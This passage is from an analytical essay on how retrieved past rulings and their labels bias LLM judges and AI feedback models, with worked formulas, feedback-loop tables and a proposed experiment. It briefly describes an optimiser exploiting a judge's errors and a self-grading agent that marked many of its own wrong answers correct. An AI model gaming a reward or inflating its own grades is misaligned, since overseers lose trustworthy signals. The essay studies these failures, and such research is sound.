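Balancing approvals and denials can also conflict with choosing similar cases. If the four nearest cases in the store are all denials, the software has to replace two of them with approvals from further down the list, which may have little to do with the new case. Wrong labels make this worse because the software can only count labels as they are stored. A denial wrongly recorded as an approval would count as one of the approvals, and the software would be especially likely to choose it if it were a near-copy of the new case.

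### Averaging repeated verdicts

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation, which is a separate problem from wrong rulings in the store. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each of 50 pairs of answers 10 times, with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs, but on the other 10, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

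Majority voting can't remove an influence that is present in every run. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) notes that more votes cannot correct errors "that the same judge makes consistently". They can also make such errors more common. If a wrong ruling gives a judge a 70% chance of approving a request it should deny, the majority of five independent votes will approve it 84% of the time. In the store experiment, taking the majority of four DeepSeek calls left the deviation almost unchanged, at 17.6 points under random flips and 43.1 under targeted ones.

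Averaging over several draws of *examples* is more promising, because a wrong ruling won't appear in all of them. If a store holds six near-copies of a request and one has a wrong label, a random draw of three will include it only half the time, always beside two correct ones. Ahmad and colleagues recommended averaging over draws for benchmark scores, not individual verdicts. For a single request, it would work only if the store held enough close matches. Otherwise, the extra draws would bring in less relevant cases. Averaging also wouldn't remove an error shared by most of the store.

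## What follows for AI feedback models that grade against written principles?

No published experiment seems to have given a feedback model retrieved past rulings, flipped their labels and measured the change in its verdicts or in the model trained on them. Applying the refund and claim results to AI feedback therefore requires inference. Labels on similar cases would probably sway a feedback model on close calls, since they swayed all three models that Yao and colleagues tested. How much the trained model would change is far less certain.

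### The closest tests

At least one developer already puts retrieved human verdicts in its grading prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how their team at Skywork AI built training data for reward models. For each new pair of responses, software retrieved similar pairs that people had already labelled and put them, with their labels, in the prompts of several language models. The software combined repeated answers from each model, then combined the results across models, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting labels.

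The retrieved examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.9 points over labelling without them. Labelling by the language models alone gained only 0.1 points over the starting model, while human labelling gained 2.3. The 0.9-point gain is modest evidence, because reward models that the team trained on three similar subsets of data differed by up to 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues also didn't test flipped or unlabelled examples, or report how many verdicts the examples changed, so the gain could have come from the examples' content rather than their labels.

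Older studies used fixed examples. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a feedback model hand-picked worked comparisons on three tasks, and these improved its agreement with people only on harmlessness. *RLCD* (2023) used the worked comparisons that Bai and colleagues wrote for Constitutional AI. The preference model agreed with people more often than chance only if the feedback model both had 30 billion parameters and saw the examples. But the assistant trained on that feedback suffered mode collapse, giving much the same reply to different prompts. The researchers suspect that the examples caused the collapse, since an assistant trained on feedback from a model of the same size without them did not collapse. They didn't test this directly, but the result is a warning that better agreement with people doesn't guarantee a better assistant.

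### From a verdict to changed behaviour

Suppose a feedback model compares two replies about the used car. Reply A admits its uncertainty in the last line, and reply B admits it at the start. The model prefers A with probability 0.50 without past rulings, and with probability 0.70 when given three rulings that favour late admissions.

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, AI feedback replaces the probability that a person would prefer A with the probability that a model does, so bias in the judge can distort what training aims for. The usual formula, which Buyl and colleagues set out, links that probability p to the rewards r of the two replies:

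p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A reward model that reproduced these verdicts exactly would therefore score the replies equally before the shift and score A higher by ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 after it.

The assistant then trains to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that behaviour, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^(0.85/β). That is a factor of 2.3 when β is 1, 5.4 when β is 0.5 and about 4,800 when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of the ideal, but a moderate shift in verdicts can still become a large shift in behaviour.

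A single shifted verdict would do almost nothing, because a reward model learns from many thousands. Random errors also do limited damage. If people prefer A 90% of the time and the judge reverses one verdict in five at random, A still wins 74% of the comparisons, and the reward model still learns to prefer it. Errors do more damage when they favour the same kind of reply each time, because a reward model can learn them as a rule. Past rulings could easily produce such errors, since one wrong ruling affects every new case that resembles it.

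Training on AI verdicts can change an assistant's behaviour. In the harmlessness experiment by Lee and colleagues, people rated 64% of replies harmless before reinforcement learning on AI feedback and 88% after it. The assistant may not learn finer preferences, though. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could closely match how people weigh competing principles, but that an assistant trained on those rewards might not learn to weigh them the same way.

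Some designs skip the reward model. Lee and colleagues also had a feedback model rate each reply from 1 to 10 during training. The software averaged the possible scores i, weighted by their probabilities,

s = Σ i × P(i)

and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, past rulings that raise a score by half a point add 0.11 to the reward. This design leaves no finished set of verdicts to inspect before training begins. With a ruling store, it would also let the assistant influence which rulings the search returns, because its replies are part of the query. Training could then favour replies that resemble past approvals, whether or not they satisfy the principle. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the general danger: over thousands of steps, an optimiser "will find the cases where it is wrong and build on them".

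### What carries over from yes-or-no verdicts

The label effect should carry over most directly to probabilities. Yao and colleagues sampled DeepSeek's verdicts repeatedly, so its approval rate estimates how probable approval was. A feedback model that records probabilities would pass on even shifts too small to change the more likely verdict. Keeping the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, as Bai and colleagues did, would reduce the damage because the target reward difference for any single comparison could not exceed ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. However, if the labels reversed a preference, the target would still favor the wrong response.

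Pairwise comparison changes the problem more, because a label such as (A) marks a reply's position rather than its quality. Suppose the judge slightly favours reply X, with a probability of 0.62 (log-odds of 0.5). If all three past rulings are labelled (A) and this adds 1 to the log-odds of (A), X's probability becomes 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. Lee and colleagues already averaged the two orders to correct for position bias. Here the average is 0.60, close to the original 0.62, so X still wins and the majority-label bias is nearly gone.

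Swapping the order of the replies can't remove an influence that follows their content. If the rulings favour a different kind of reply and lower the log-odds of X by 1 in both positions, X gets 0.38 each time. This is the influence that matters for near-copies, and pairwise comparison doesn't protect against it.

Near-copies may be rarer among pairs, though, because both responses have to resemble those in the past ruling, or at least differ from each other in the same way. When Liu and colleagues searched for new pairs to label, they matched the conversation and a description of the desired qualities, not the responses. Such a search can return a similar conversation in which the two responses differed in another way. For such rulings, the 9-to-23-point effects that Yao and colleagues measured with merely related cases are probably a better guide than 42 points.

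The facts contrast may matter less in pairwise comparison, because a judge that becomes equally strict about both replies still prefers the same one. This also applies to graded scores when training uses only the differences between replies to the same prompt, but not when there is a fixed pass mark. The nearest evidence on graded scores comes from Kapetanovic and colleagues, but they tested the effect of an earlier score for the same text, so the size of the effect from a similar past case is unknown.

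How often a feedback model faces a close call also matters. Many comparisons are probably close, because both responses often come from the same assistant. Lee and colleagues had people rate harmlessness one response at a time because many responses were equally safe and so hard to rank. Not every close comparison is important, but past rulings could turn many near-ties into a consistent preference.

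### When verdicts return as past rulings

A designer may store a judge's verdicts and show them to it again in later cases. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) proposes a related method, in which the judge's instruction prompt changes as it works through cases. A store of verdicts would instead show the judge the verdicts themselves, including the wrong ones.

A simple calculation illustrates what could happen. Suppose the judge decides a round of cases, its verdicts become the past rulings for the next round, and the new verdicts then replace the old ones. Let d be the error in the approval rate, in percentage points. Let L be the label effect written as a fraction, which is 0.417 for DeepSeek with near-copies. If the effect is linear, each extra percentage point of approvals in the store adds 0.417 points to the next round's approval rate:

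next d = b + L × d

Here b is the standing bias, an error that the judge adds in every round whatever the store contains. If b is zero, an initial error shrinks to L times its size each round; otherwise the error approaches b / (1 − L). The table shows an initial error of 10 points and a standing bias of 5 points, using the label effects for near-copies (0.417) and for near-copies of another request (0.09).

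| Round | One-off error, L = 0.417 | One-off error, L = 0.09 | Standing bias, L = 0.417 | Standing bias, L = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

Under these assumptions, the effect of a one-off labeling error in the store fades, but a consistent bias grows. A 5-point bias grows by nearly three quarters when the store is full of near-copies of the case being graded, and by only a tenth when the stored cases are just related to it.

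Real stores would break the assumptions. DENY labels moved DeepSeek about twice as far as APPROVE labels, so a bias towards denial could grow more than the table suggests. If the store keeps old rulings instead of replacing them, a one-off error will fade more slowly. An average can also hide a few cases on which the labels have an overwhelming effect. The facts of past cases also influence verdicts, separately from the labels. If the verdicts are used to train an assistant, its new replies will differ from the ones in the store.

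The linear formula also hides the possibility that early verdicts become permanent. Suppose the labels' push on the log-odds runs from −k when the whole store consists of denials to +k when it consists of approvals. For a case that the judge would otherwise approve half the time, the approval rate p settles where

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(2p − 1)))

When k is 2 or less, the only solution is 50%. Above 2, the 50% solution becomes unstable, and a small early majority grows until the judge mostly approves or mostly denies. A k of 2 corresponds to a label effect of 76 points. The average effects in the refund experiments were all smaller, but the Steam request went from no approvals in six tries to six. If an example store filled up with near-copies of a request like that, whichever verdict became common first might stay common.

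There is some evidence of such a loop in Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. Their agent turned questions into database queries. It graded its own attempts without seeing the correct answer, stored them with the grades, and consulted the four most similar attempts for each new question. The more of the trusted attempts it retrieved were wrong, the more often the agent failed. Its error rate was about

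e = 0.32 + 0.38p

where p is the share of trusted attempts that are wrong. The agent graded 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones as correct. The share of new trusted attempts that are wrong is therefore 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)), which equals p when p is 0.45. Asadolahi and colleagues observed 0.42. Without the loop, the same grading errors would have given 0.28.

The match is encouraging but isn't a fully independent test, because the model's parameters came from the same agent as the observed share. The agent was also solving problems with definite answers, not applying vague principles. Its flawed memory still helped slightly, raising its accuracy from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%. A ruling store could likewise be useful overall even if it leads the judge to repeat some mistakes.

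### Why agreement is a poor sign of success

Designers often want past rulings to make verdicts more consistent, but repeated verdicts can agree more often while being right less often. Suppose the right answer to a request is denial, and the judge approves it 30% of the time. Two runs then agree 58% of the time, and 70% of the verdicts are right. If adding wrong APPROVE rulings raises the approval rate to 95%, agreement rises to about 90%, but only 5% of the verdicts are right.

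Using several different models doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to check Claude Haiku 4.5's stored answers to factual questions. When all three gave the same verdict, it was right only 21% of the time. The errors of the two strongest checkers had a correlation of 0.69. A check that looked up outside evidence tracked the truth much better. Judges that all read the same wrong ruling have another reason to make the same mistakes.

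Consistent errors are worse for training than scattered ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias", in contrast to human feedback, which is noisier but less biased. Past rulings could reduce the noise further while leaving the bias unchanged or increasing it.

Designers would also need to repeat the comparison with fresh human verdicts from time to time, because a judge can drift. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the policy that people intend, and notes that a change in the cases alone can cause it. A ruling store that refills itself adds another cause, since the judge's prompt keeps changing even when its instructions and weights don't.

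### A direct test

A direct test could start with single replies that a feedback model approves or denies under written principles. A panel of people would first judge every reply without seeing past rulings or any model's verdict. Panelists should be able to mark a case as undecided, because forcing an answer would make a vague principle look clearer than it is.

Each model would then decide each case with no past rulings, with unlabelled ones, with correctly labelled ones and with ones whose labels are flipped. The past rulings should include both near-copies of the case and merely related cases, and each verdict should be correct for some of them. Half the cases to be decided should be clear and half borderline. The experimenter should select them separately for each model, using trial runs excluded from the results, since a case that is borderline for one model may be easy for another.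 Testing several sizes of model from one family would show whether the link found earlier between size and label-following holds for this task.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result in favour of past rulings | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels and no rulings | The benefit of a store without errors | More verdicts match the panel's | Verdicts agree more with each other, but not with the panel |
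| Unlabelled and no rulings | The influence of the facts | Verdicts move towards the panel's | Verdicts move away from the panel's |
| Correct labels and unlabelled | What the recorded verdicts add | A further gain in accuracy | No gain, so the labels bring only risk |
| Flipped labels and no rulings | The cost of wrong rulings | Little loss, and none on clear cases | A large loss, especially on clear cases |
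| Near-copies and related cases | Sensitivity to relevance | Labels matter less when a case is less relevant | Labels matter as much on cases the panel calls irrelevant |

The label effect is the difference between results with correct labels and results with flipped ones. On its own, it isn't evidence for or against past rulings. For open cases, the panel should say which past rulings are relevant, and a good judge would follow those and disregard the rest.

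The accuracy results can also show how clean a store has to be. Let g be the gain in accuracy from correct rulings over none, and h the loss from wrong ones. If a share w of cases gets wrong rulings and the rest get correct ones, rulings help on average when

w < g / (g + h)

If right rulings added 6 points and wrong ones subtracted 14, for example, retrieved rulings would help only if fewer than 30% of cases got wrong ones. This calculation assumes that each set of retrieved rulings is entirely right or entirely wrong, so a designer should also test mixed sets.

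The experiment would have to be larger than the refund study to give precise answers. With 65 requests under nine policies, that study's interval for DeepSeek's label effect extended about 10 points on either side of the estimate. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many cases and principles, or about 260 borderline cases under 36 principles. Adding as many clear cases and judging every case six times in each of 13 conditions would take about 41,000 verdicts per model, or 162,000 for four model sizes. That total is about twice the number of calls in Temkit's study, so the cost shouldn't be prohibitive.

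The experimenter should then run the same conditions as pairwise comparisons and use the software to train one reward model on each set of verdicts. If flipped rulings changed many verdicts but the reward models still ranked new replies as the panel did, the errors would be mostly averaging out. If the reward models learned to prefer the kind of reply the flipped rulings favoured, the experimenter should train a small assistant on each and count how often it produces such replies. The experimenter should also check how varied the assistant's replies are, because the collapse reported in *RLCD* would not show up in a measure of agreement.
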